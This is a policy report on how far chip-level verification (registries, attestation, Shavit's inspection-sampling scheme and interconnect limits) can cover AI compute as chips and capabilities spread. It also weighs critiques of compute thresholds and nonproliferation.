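# The spread of AI compute and the reach of hardware-based verification

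## What chip-level verification is and what limits its reach

Hardware-based verification, or chip-level verification, uses mechanisms in AI chips or attached equipment to check compliance with rules on artificial intelligence. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. The rules may be export controls on where a chip can go, the terms of a possible treaty, or domestic rules such as a requirement to report very large training runs. In each case, someone other than the chip's owner wants evidence that does not depend on the owner's word.

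AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Analysts measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. They measure the capacity of a group of chips by its speed, often in H100-equivalents, which are multiples of the speed of one Nvidia H100.

### Why compute became a handle for AI rules

A developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to build a model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected and measured, access to it can be restricted, and a small number of companies dominate its supply chain.

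AI compute is detectable because large sites are hard to miss. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon's cloud business had recently announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses to train a system. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is also quantifiable. Sastry and colleagues note that "chips can be counted", and, unlike the talent of a research team, their speed, memory and connections have published specifications.

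Chip-level verification is a practical proposal partly because so few companies make advanced chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips and Samsung had the rest, according to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues. One Dutch firm, ASML, made all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for that production. These shares are several years old, but *How to Catch a GPU*, a more recent survey by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), still describes TSMC as the maker of almost all advanced logic chips and counts only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. A regulator who wanted every new AI chip to carry some feature would therefore have few factories to deal with. The requirement would also leave nearly all other chips unaffected, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025%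 of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues.

Rules of this kind usually apply only above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and adds duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ operations until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Treaty proposals vary far more. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight. Four of them give a number, and their thresholds for banning a training run outright range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One of the four would also require monitoring of any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s.

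Nobody currently checks these numbers independently. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has built a technical means of confirming them.

### The main kinds of mechanism

Chips are only one source of evidence for verification. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, and only two of them, location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, depend on special hardware. The other eight include satellite images, customs records, whistleblowers and inspections. For chips sold abroad, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts checks by whether they establish where the chip is, who is using it, or for what purpose. The hardware mechanisms below differ in which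 of these they can establish and in maturity, ranging from features already on sale to designs on paper.

Location verification confirms roughly where a chip is, usually by measuring how long the chip takes to respond to a server at a known location. It is directly relevant to export controls, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity or the software it runs, which outsiders can then check. A workload report is a similar statement about what the chip has been doing. In the scheme of O'Gara and colleagues, these reports could cover the amount of computation, the type of work (AI or something else), or details such as whether a developer ran a particular safety test, without the developer handing over the model.

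A third mechanism licenses the chip for a set amount of work. Once that work is done, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new cryptographic key from the licensing authority. Intel already sells some processor features on a similar basis, for purely commercial reasons.

Limits on links between chips restrict cluster size. Training a leading model requires very fast connections among thousands of chips, so a manufacturer could let each chip communicate at full speed only within a fixed group, or build in a cap that only an authorised body can raise. Small users would notice little. The approach becomes less effective as distributed training improves, in which one model is trained on chips at several sites linked by ordinary networks.

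Finally, some measuring devices sit outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, which record the data that passes between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power use. A power reading indicates how hard a chip worked but not what it computed, so inspectors would compare it with what the owner had declared. Some versions of these devices have the advantage that they could be added to chips already in use.

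### Reach as a product of three shares

A mechanism that works perfectly on the chips that carry it may still leave most of the relevant chips untouched. Reach is the share of the compute able to break a rule that a working verification mechanism covers. It breaks down into three parts:

Reach = known share × fitted share × working share

The known share is the part of the relevant compute that the verifier knows about. A chip registry, which records who holds each AI chip and where, would directly raise this share. Without one, researchers have to reconstruct ownership from public evidence. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the research institute Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about 78%, to an owning company. Counting all of these chips as "known" is generous, since knowing which company owns a chip doesn't establish where it is.

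The fitted share is the part of the known compute that carries a mechanism, whether the manufacturer built it in or someone attached it later. O'Gara and colleagues point out that factories are making growing numbers of chips without such mechanisms, and that each year of delay adds to the installed base of chips already sold and in use, which are harder to govern.

The working share is the part of the fitted compute whose mechanism works and which the verifier is allowed to check. The mechanism has to withstand tampering by an owner who has physical access to the chip, and the owner or the host government has to allow the check. Experts disagree about how hard it is to make the mechanism tamper-resistant enough for use between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production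 at scale, to "total impossibility".

As a hypothetical example, if a verifier knows of 90% of the relevant compute, 60% of that has a mechanism, and 90% of the mechanisms work and are open to checks, then reach is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 49%, even though each share is at least 60%. Reach can never exceed the smallest share, so improving that share helps most. Raising the share of known compute with a mechanism from 60% to 90% would increase reach to about 73%, while a registry of all relevant compute would increase it only to 54%.

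Someone who means to break a rule does not pick chips at random, so a reach of 49% does not mean a 49% chance of catching a violation. Baker and colleagues similarly judge a whole verification system to be about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator would choose that part. It therefore matters who holds the uncovered half. One owner with enough uncovered chips to break the rule alone is a more serious gap than thousands of holders who would first have to pool theirs.

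### How diffusion changes the product

Diffusion is the spread of AI chips, access to them, or AI capabilities to more organisations and countries. It has at least three forms, which affect different parts of the product, though people often discuss it as a single trend.

When chips spread to more owners in more places, the known share falls first, because there are more holdings to record and more of them are small. The working share may fall next, because the government of each additional country with a large stock of chips has to consent to checks. Baker and colleagues note that such a country could misuse its compute directly or rent it to someone else.

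More chipmakers would tend to lower mainly the fitted share. A mechanism designed for Nvidia's products does not automatically work on the chips that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have been designing, which is why O'Gara and colleagues warn against tailoring mechanisms too closely to today's most common models. A maker in a country outside the agreement might fit no mechanism, or fit one that other states do not trust, which would lower the working share as well. If five companies design chips and TSMC manufactures all of them, a verifier has more designs to adapt to but can still count the chips at one manufacturer. A second set of advanced factories that the verifier could not observe would do more damage, because it would also lower the known share.

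The third form, a fall in the compute needed for a given capability, changes the total from which the shares are calculated. Chips get faster, factories make more of them, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. If a dangerous capability once required a cluster of a size that twenty organisations owned, and now requires one of a size that two hundred own, the set of chips that matter has grown even though none has moved. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold has to come down over time to keep covering the same capability. To extend the invented example above, suppose the relevant compute starts at 10 million H100-equivalents and a fall in requirements adds another 5 million in smaller holdings. The verifier knows of half of them, and none carries a mechanism.

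| Illustrative figures, millions of H100-equivalents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compute able to break the rule | 10 | 15 |
| Known to the verifier | 9 | 11.5 |
| Known and fitted | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Fitted, working and open to checks | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Reach | 49% | 32% |

In this example, reach has fallen by a third even though the verifier has lost nothing. If a government left the threshold where it was, measured reach would hold steady, but developers could build the capability that prompted the rule while staying below the threshold.

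AI capability can also spread without any chips changing hands. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running a single copy takes far fewer, perhaps a few dozen according to Sastry and colleagues (2024). A rule on training cannot stop the spread of a model whose parameters are already public, and a rule on use would have to cover every machine that can run it.

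Most people who use AI chips rent them from a cloud company, often one in another country, so a chip can stay where its export licence allows and still serve a customer the licence was meant to exclude. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the renting of capacity in other jurisdictions among the limits of any verification that depends on location or on tracing shipments. Checks on the customer's identity and reports on the workload address this problem.

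### Four views and the facts that divide them

People disagree about what to expect and what to do about it, and their positions fall roughly into four groups. The first is that production is so concentrated, and leading models need so much hardware, that verification can stay workable for years if governments get mechanisms built into the chips soon. The second is that capability will spread faster than any mechanism can follow, so verification at the frontier can at best give societies time to prepare their defences. People who hold the third view want to keep the problem small by limiting where AI chips can go, through export controls or by gathering chips into a limited number of monitored sites. The fourth is that chips should spread with verification built in, since a government that can see how a chip is used has less reason to forbid its sale. These positions overlap, and a person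 might hold the first about the next five years and the second about the next fifteen. Much of the disagreement is factual. People differ on whether the ownership and manufacture of AI chips are spreading, and on how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. They also differ on whether small or undeclared sites can do significant work, whether a verifier can find those sites, and whether any mechanism can cover older chips and the chips of states that distrust one another.

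## The case that a concentrated supply chain keeps verification workable

People who expect verification to cover nearly all the compute that matters usually start by pointing out that very few plants can make advanced AI chips. Governments that watched those plants could count the chips as they left, record who bought them, and later inspect a sample to find out how the owners had used them. Small users would hardly notice, because the rules in question concern training runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

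### From the factory to a register of chips

The concentration at ASML and TSMC continues further down the chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip most AI developers use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held most of the data centres outside China that could train a large model. A country building an independent chain would probably need a long time to catch up, because ASML's lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

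Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on TSMC and the three memory makers suggest that most of this picture still holds in 2026. The evidence for ASML's monopoly is two years older, and even then Sastry and colleagues noted that some analysts thought other methods could produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently. Nvidia's share is the figure most likely to be out of date, since several of its largest customers now design their own chips, but that matters little to someone counting chips at the foundry.

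Because the supply chain is concentrated, a chip registry would make it possible to track who holds which chips. Sastry and colleagues describe a registry in which makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, so that auditors can check the records and determine who is liable when a chip goes missing. Each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to copy, although engineers still have to find a cheap way to add one without harming the chip. A factory could in principle leave some of its output unreported, but Sastry and colleagues think this unlikely and suggest that instruments on the manufacturing equipment, or checks on purchases of materials, would expose it.

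*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how chips might be tracked from factory to owner. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide able to make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the level used for efficient AI training, and suggested filming their key machines continuously, much as inspectors do at nuclear fuel plants. Tracking is harder after the factory, because the companies that cut and package finished wafers are less concentrated than those that make them. Each holder would therefore have to account for the wafers or chips it received, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any that disappeared. Once a chip reached its final owner, a directory would list its number under that owner's name, and the owner would report any resale or damage.

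### Shavit's scheme, step by step

A directory establishes who owns a chip but not how they use it. To check use, Shavit imagines a "verifier", such as a foreign government or an international agency, that examines the training done by a "prover", which is a company or state. He assumes that the prover will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant.

While a model trains, its parameters are spread over many chips, each holding a piece in memory. At random moments, each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, copies that piece to the owner's storage and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint, since nobody can practically find other data with the same hash. The chip then either stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. In Shavit's worked example, each chip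 does this about once every ten days.

The developer keeps a transcript of the training run: the data in the order the model received it, the settings, and copies of the whole model at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript. Because training is nearly repeatable, repeating it from the true transcript should closely reproduce the piece of the model that the chip recorded, and Shavit hopes that a false transcript that did the same would be very hard to construct.

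Inspectors then pick chips at random from the directory. They can visit the data centre, or the owner can send the servers to a neutral site, which may suit owners who don't want foreign inspectors in the building. For each chip, the inspectors confirm the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They need to see the chip itself because, as Shavit accepts, someone with unlimited physical access can defeat its built-in protections. Most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide from a later inspection.

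The last step takes place on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats selected segments of the training and compares the results with the records. If they match, it runs the test the rule requires, which might concern the total FLOP, the type of training data or the finished model's benchmark score. The verifier learns whether the run passed but never sees the model or the data. If the prover refuses to take part, the verifier can treat the refusal as a sign that the prover may have broken the rule.

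Shavit uses nuclear power as a precedent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, and since 1970 states have relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check which purpose they are used for. The comparison is useful for inspections, but Shavit's scheme also requires the inspected equipment to record its own use accurately.

### How many chips inspectors would have to check

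The cost of the scheme depends largely on the size of the sample. Suppose that a forbidden run uses a fraction f of all registered chips, and that each of those chips holds a record of it. One randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − f of having played no part. The probability that a sample of s chips misses the run altogether is (1 − f)ˢ. For a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the run, inspectors need

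(1 − f)ˢ ≤ 0.05, which gives s ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

If 20 million chips were registered, which is close to Epoch AI's count of leading AI chips, a run on 10,000 of them would use 0.05% of the total, and inspectors would have to sample about 6,000 chips to detect it. To detect a run on 100 chips, they would have to sample about 600,000. These figures are this report's calculation, not Shavit's.

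Shavit's derivation leads to the same rule. In its simplified form, his formula is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − H/(aTC)),

where p is the desired probability of detection, H the FLOP in the run, a the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips in the directory. H/(aT) is the number of chips the run needs, so H/(aTC) is the fraction f. The full formula also allows for chips that happened to make no record. At one record every ten days, about 5% of the chips in a 30-day run would have none, which raises the sample from 6,000 to about 6,300.

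To catch a run soon after it ended, inspectors would have to draw this sample over the length of the run. They would need 6,000 checks a year for year-long runs and about 73,000 a year (6,000 every 30 days) for 30-day runs. The last column below uses Shavit's estimate that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year.

| Run to be detected, among 20 million chips | Samples over the run | Samples per year | Inspectors |
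|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for a year | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 chips for 30 days | 6,000 | 73,000 | 73 |
| 100 chips for a year | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600 |
| 100 chips for 30 days | 600,000 | 7.3 million | 7,300 |

At full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, somewhat above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A hundred would perform 2.6 × 10²³ in the same time, slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Inspectors could therefore police runs around the EU's threshold with a modest staff but would need a very large one for runs the size of GPT-3.

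Shavit's own example falls between these cases. He calculated that if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end would take 232,000 samples a year. At 1,000 samples per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A treaty that banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest such limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, would need roughly ten times as many inspectors as Shavit's example.

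A violator gains little by changing how many chips a run uses or how long it lasts. Shavit calculated that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long, because inspectors draw more samples while it lasts. Spreading the same work over more chips never lowers the chance of detection. The number of samples inspectors need each year is three times the ratio of what all registered chips could compute in a year to the total compute of the run.

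Supporters of the scheme concentrate on the frontier because of this ratio. If the largest runs grow as fast as the world's stock of compute, the number of samples needed to catch them stays about the same. But if the stock doubled every year while the FLOP needed for a fixed capability halved, catching a run that reached that capability would take four times as many samples after one year and sixteen times as many after two. Shavit acknowledges this trend, but he expects runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few samples for the foreseeable future.

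The formula also slightly overstates what a verifier can detect, because a record proves a violation only if the chip made it after the run had passed the limit. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least twice the permitted size. A verifier could compensate by targeting half the limit, which would double the required sample. Sampling can't detect chips missing from the directory, so for these the scheme depends entirely on the tracking described above.

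### Adding checks that need no special chip

No verifier could operate the whole scheme today, because many of the chips already sold lack the necessary security features and there is no known reliable way to tell a true transcript from a false one. Later researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid relying on a single mechanism.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the owner used the declared chips as claimed, whether that use complied with the rule, whether the same chips had other, undeclared uses, and whether there are large groups of undeclared chips. They identify six layers of checks and argue that each could eventually answer all four questions largely without help from the others. One layer uses security features inside the chip, and two use attached devices (network taps and sensors). The other three rely on people, through protected whistleblowing,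 staff interviews, and the ordinary work of national intelligence agencies.

The checks that rely on people need no change to any chip and could start much sooner. They work because large AI projects are hard to run with few staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared and meet regularly and privately with the verifier. Baker and colleagues say nobody knows how reliable this would be, since a determined state might involve only a small, well-vetted group. They also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people able to notice a violation.

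The benefit of combining layers depends on how closely their failures are linked. Suppose, for illustration, that three layers would each catch a particular violation 60% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, the three together would catch it about 94% of the time. In practice, a state able to defeat the technical checks would probably watch its staff closely too, so the true figure would be lower. But Baker and colleagues argue that a whistleblower programme also makes the technical checks harder to defeat, because interfering with a chip or its design takes skilled people, any of whom might talk.

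Physical access can also make up for missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech approach that could begin at once, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Like Shavit, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on searches for secret data centres, because chips come through a narrow supply chain, while a hidden site may be difficult to detect and distributed training lets several sites act as one.

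Scher and Thiergart also see promise in limiting the links between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have an outside link fast enough to send text answers to customers but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Companies could still use most of their chips to serve customers, but those chips would be far less useful for a forbidden run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by looking at the equipment, without seeing the owner's code, and Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

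### How long the preparation would take

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. They think states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a shared international goal. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after the five years, because the devices move around and states are unwilling to expose them.

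Their optimism about data centres carries some weight because they deliberately assumed difficult conditions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. Under one plan they think would survive these conditions, states would fit data centres with simple devices built only for verification and set up a jointly checked data centre to analyse sensitive information without revealing it. This plan requires more of governments than the simplest version of the supply-chain argument does, because if training can spread over many sites, small data centres need checking as well as large ones.

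Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even if states need verification very soon, provided that governments want it enough to open their facilities. Most of the mechanisms they review still need years of research. One exception is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues give no date, but warn that a violator could probably bypass both on-chip and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems.

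These estimates are expert judgements, and nobody has tested any of the full systems against a hostile state. Still, they suggest that governments could start with registration, inspections and whistleblower protection, add attached devices within a few years, and build stronger features into later generations of chips.

Once a mechanism was ready, growth in chip production would reduce the share of compute that lacked it. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new chip carried the mechanism, older chips would make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. A large violation using older chips would therefore become smaller relative to the frontier, but it would still be possible, because the chips would still exist and a violator needs only enough of them for one run.

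### The limits that supporters concede

Money and engineering might solve some of the remaining problems. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand a capable state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing that a chip can be trusted. Hardware faults usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. These problems are a major reason they are interested in separate devices, which a verifier could design for security alone. However, the sensors in these devices would sit outside the chip, where their readings are imprecise and could miss a fairly small undeclared use.

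Shavit also noted that climate scientists and other researchers run large calculations on the same chips, and he knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from neural network training. Until somebody finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those that the prover had opened to monitoring. He proposed that verifiers press for monitoring of a larger share over time. Because of these exemptions, the share of chips that verification covers could stay well below 100% even if every chip were registered and every mechanism were sound.

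Scale is a more basic limit. Baker and colleagues confine their conclusions to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Below that level, a verifier would need more precise methods and would have to intrude on small companies and eventually on people's own computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. Sastry and colleagues want such rules to exclude small-scale computing, although they recognise that some specialised models could be dangerous without needing much compute. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its parameters and run it on far less hardware. The case for near-complete coverage therefore applies only to large training runs and to other uses of AI that also take thousands of chips.

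Baker and colleagues, who support verification, say it probably cannot prevent violations of a specific compute or capability limit indefinitely. They see its purpose as overseeing systems at or near the frontier, so that societies can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If the defences took longer than expected, states could add rules on chip production and perhaps on costly research into algorithms, but both sets of rules would be expensive.

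Relying on a concentrated supply chain also creates a political problem. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the risks of governing compute, because states that dislike the controls have a reason to build their own supply chain. They also warn that a registry could help a corrupt or oppressive government, and that detailed reports on who is training what would attract spies. A scheme that seemed to serve only the countries that now dominate chipmaking would give other countries more reason to look for alternatives. Verification therefore depends on participating states gaining enough from each other's restraint to keep accepting inspections, and Shavit says his scheme works only with the prover's continuing consent.

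## The case that spreading capability will outrun verification

Verification that covers only work on thousands of chips will miss a capability once far fewer chips can produce it. Some researchers conclude that governments should use the time before then to prepare. Others think rules on compute are the wrong tool from the start.

### Why a capability reaches more actors over time

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread with a simple model. They begin with the money, i, that a developer invests in training compute. Hardware price-performance, f_h, determines how many FLOP that money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how well a model trained with those FLOP performs on a direct measure, such as its error on test data. Together they give the model's performance, p:

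p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chip designers keep lowering the price of each operation, and researchers keep finding algorithms that need fewer operations. As a result, the same investment produces a better model next year than it does today, an improvement called the performance effect.

The access effect follows from it. Suppose that training a model of performance p* costs i* dollars today. Next year, i* dollars will buy a model that performs better than p*. As long as performance rises smoothly with spending, a smaller sum will then be enough to reach p*, so more actors will be able to afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had earlier derived the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

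To show how the effects combine, Pilz and colleagues follow three actors with fixed budgets. A large developer spends heavily to advance the frontier, a second company trains models for its own products without trying to lead, and an individual or small research group has very little to spend. "Capability X" is anything a model can do once its performance passes a certain level. In the invented figures below, the actors' budgets are $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, and the cost of training falls a hundredfold in each period.

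| Period | Cost of a model with Capability X | Who can afford it | Cost in period 0 of what the large developer can now train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody | $100 million |
| 1 | $100 million | Large developer | $10 billion |
| 2 | $1 million | Large developer and second company | $1 trillion |
| 3 | $10,000 | All three | $100 trillion |

By the time an individual can train a model with a given capability, a large developer can train a far more capable one. Access has widened, but the large developer is still ahead and will probably be the first to discover new capabilities.

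The model also implies how long a capability takes to spread, although Pilz and colleagues do not give a formula. If efficiency gains stretch everyone's money by the same factor, a leader spends R times as much as a smaller actor, and training costs fall by a factor of g each year, then the smaller actor reaches the same capability after

ln R / ln g years.

A hundredfold difference in budgets gives a delay of 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, and two years if they fall tenfold. Leaders can lengthen the delay by spending more. The largest investors were doubling their spending on training compute every two years when Pilz and colleagues wrote. Leaders also keep more of their algorithmic advances secret than they used to, and some design their own chips.

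The delay is also shorter for tasks with a performance ceiling. For example, programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so leaders had little room to improve and others caught up. If a developer publishes its model's parameters, or a thief steals them, the delay ends at once.

### What oversight of the largest developers can catch

Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing compute can still address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They expect most of the dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, to appear first in the largest general-purpose models. A government that watches the few organisations able to train such models would therefore see most new dangers when they first appear. It could also respond to some of them quickly, because running a model for millions of users also takes a great deal of compute, and cloud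 companies could shut down a model that was causing harm.

The qualification matters because oversight of only the largest developers gradually misses more of the models with any given capability. In the invented example, a government that watched only the $100 million developer would see every model with Capability X in period 1. In period 2 it would miss the second company, and in period 3 it would miss everyone with $10,000 to spend.

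In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the time, and those systems keep needing very large clusters. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Toner compares pursuing a fixed-capability target to an imaginary world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

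Much of the apparent disagreement about verification comes from confusing these targets. Shavit's inspection scheme works best against runs near the frontier, where the required sample stays roughly constant. Toner is pessimistic about using chip features against terrorists, who need only a fixed capability, but thinks similar features might, after much more technical work, help verify US-China agreements on advanced AI.

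Regulators who set a compute threshold have to choose whether it should follow a fixed capability or the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. A regulator who left either threshold unchanged would have more models to supervise every year. Lowering it to follow a fixed capability, as Koopmanschap and Barten recommend, would add still more. Raising it with the frontier would keep the number manageable but would exempt models as capable as those that prompted the rule.

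Some specialised models escape such oversight from the beginning. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. They worry that similar biological models could help someone develop a weapon.

### Stronger objections to rules on compute

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted by Ansari, argues that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One reason is that a developer can improve a finished model's answers by giving it more compute each time someone uses it, which adds nothing to the training total. Developers can also build on existing models, so the compute used in the last stage of training is a poor measure of what the resulting model can do.

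If Hooker is right, even perfect verification would only enforce a poorly chosen rule. Defenders of thresholds accept part of her criticism. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes them as imperfect and insufficient on their own, and proposes research on how to update them and combine them with capability tests or user counts. A threshold used this way only identifies which models deserve a closer look. This is easier than measuring danger, and a rough correlation between compute and capability is enough for it.

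In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AI is not a separate thing to govern. He sees "AI" as a loose label for applications of a global system of computing devices, networks, data and software. Governing it would require control over chip production, cloud companies, data and software, and no state has authority over all of these. He also argues that such control would harm free expression, competition and experimentation. In *The Myth of AGI*, he traces the fear of artificial general intelligence to a set of fallacies, so his objection is not only about feasibility.

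Mueller's argument is too broad as an objection to verifying the very largest training runs. Those runs use a tiny fraction of the world's chips, and a rule about them can leave the rest of computing alone. The argument is much stronger against a permanent rule on a fixed capability, because such a rule would eventually have to cover ordinary computers, and controlling AI would then mean controlling computing.

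The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) responds to Anthropic's suggestion that the world should have the option of slowing frontier development. In it, Mueller's research group argues that rival states would not trust each other enough to stop, and would not want foreign inspectors examining their most advanced systems. It adds that even if inspectors could detect every violation, complying governments could not enforce the agreement against a sufficiently large and powerful state. The group had earlier tried to promote a neutral international body for identifying who was behind cyberattacks, and learned that the obstacle was getting rival states to commit to such an institution rather than knowing what to do.

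Better engineering cannot supply that commitment, so the Internet Governance Project has identified a real limit on the share of chips that a verifier may check. But states refuse to commit partly because they fear the other side will cheat, and a reliable way to detect cheating would reduce that fear. They would still have other reasons to refuse, such as the military advantage each side hopes to gain.

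In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) oppose what they call nonproliferation, or policies that try to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. They consider such policies unenforceable because the technical knowledge is already widespread, states and rich organisations can easily afford the training, and costs keep falling. Surveillance of data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so they expect governments to resort to increasingly draconian measures to keep it working.

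They also think nonproliferation makes societies more fragile. If a few companies supply every model, one flaw can affect thousands of products at once, as happened when computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. If a government relies on keeping a capability scarce, a single leak of a model's parameters leaves it with little protection.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. This conflicts with the supply chain evidence, because a frontier training run still needs thousands of chips that very few factories can make. Their claim is much closer to the truth for capabilities that other developers can already reproduce cheaply. They think publicly available models trail the frontier by at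 most a few months. If so, restricting the frontier would delay the spread of its capabilities only briefly.

Kapoor and Narayanan leave more room for verification than their language suggests. They describe checks on models before release as a relatively mild measure that could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. They also recommend transparency requirements for developers and protection for whistleblowers, whatever the future of AI turns out to be, and Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers as one of their layers of verification. But Kapoor and Narayanan reject using such information to keep a capability scarce indefinitely.

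### Preparing for a capability before it spreads

Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments and companies know roughly what malicious people will soon be able to do and can act on it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a complement to policies that change what AI systems can do, and calls a society's capacity to adapt "resilience".

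Early warning has to come mostly from the leading developers, because they encounter new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require these companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results publicly or with selected agencies. Some companies already run trials that measure how much a model helps people with tasks related to biological weapons. OpenAI stated that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner takes this as a sign that the time to prepare had already begun. Verification could support these warnings by confirming that a developer ran the required tests. It could not improve the tests themselves, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangers may become apparent only after many people have access to a model.

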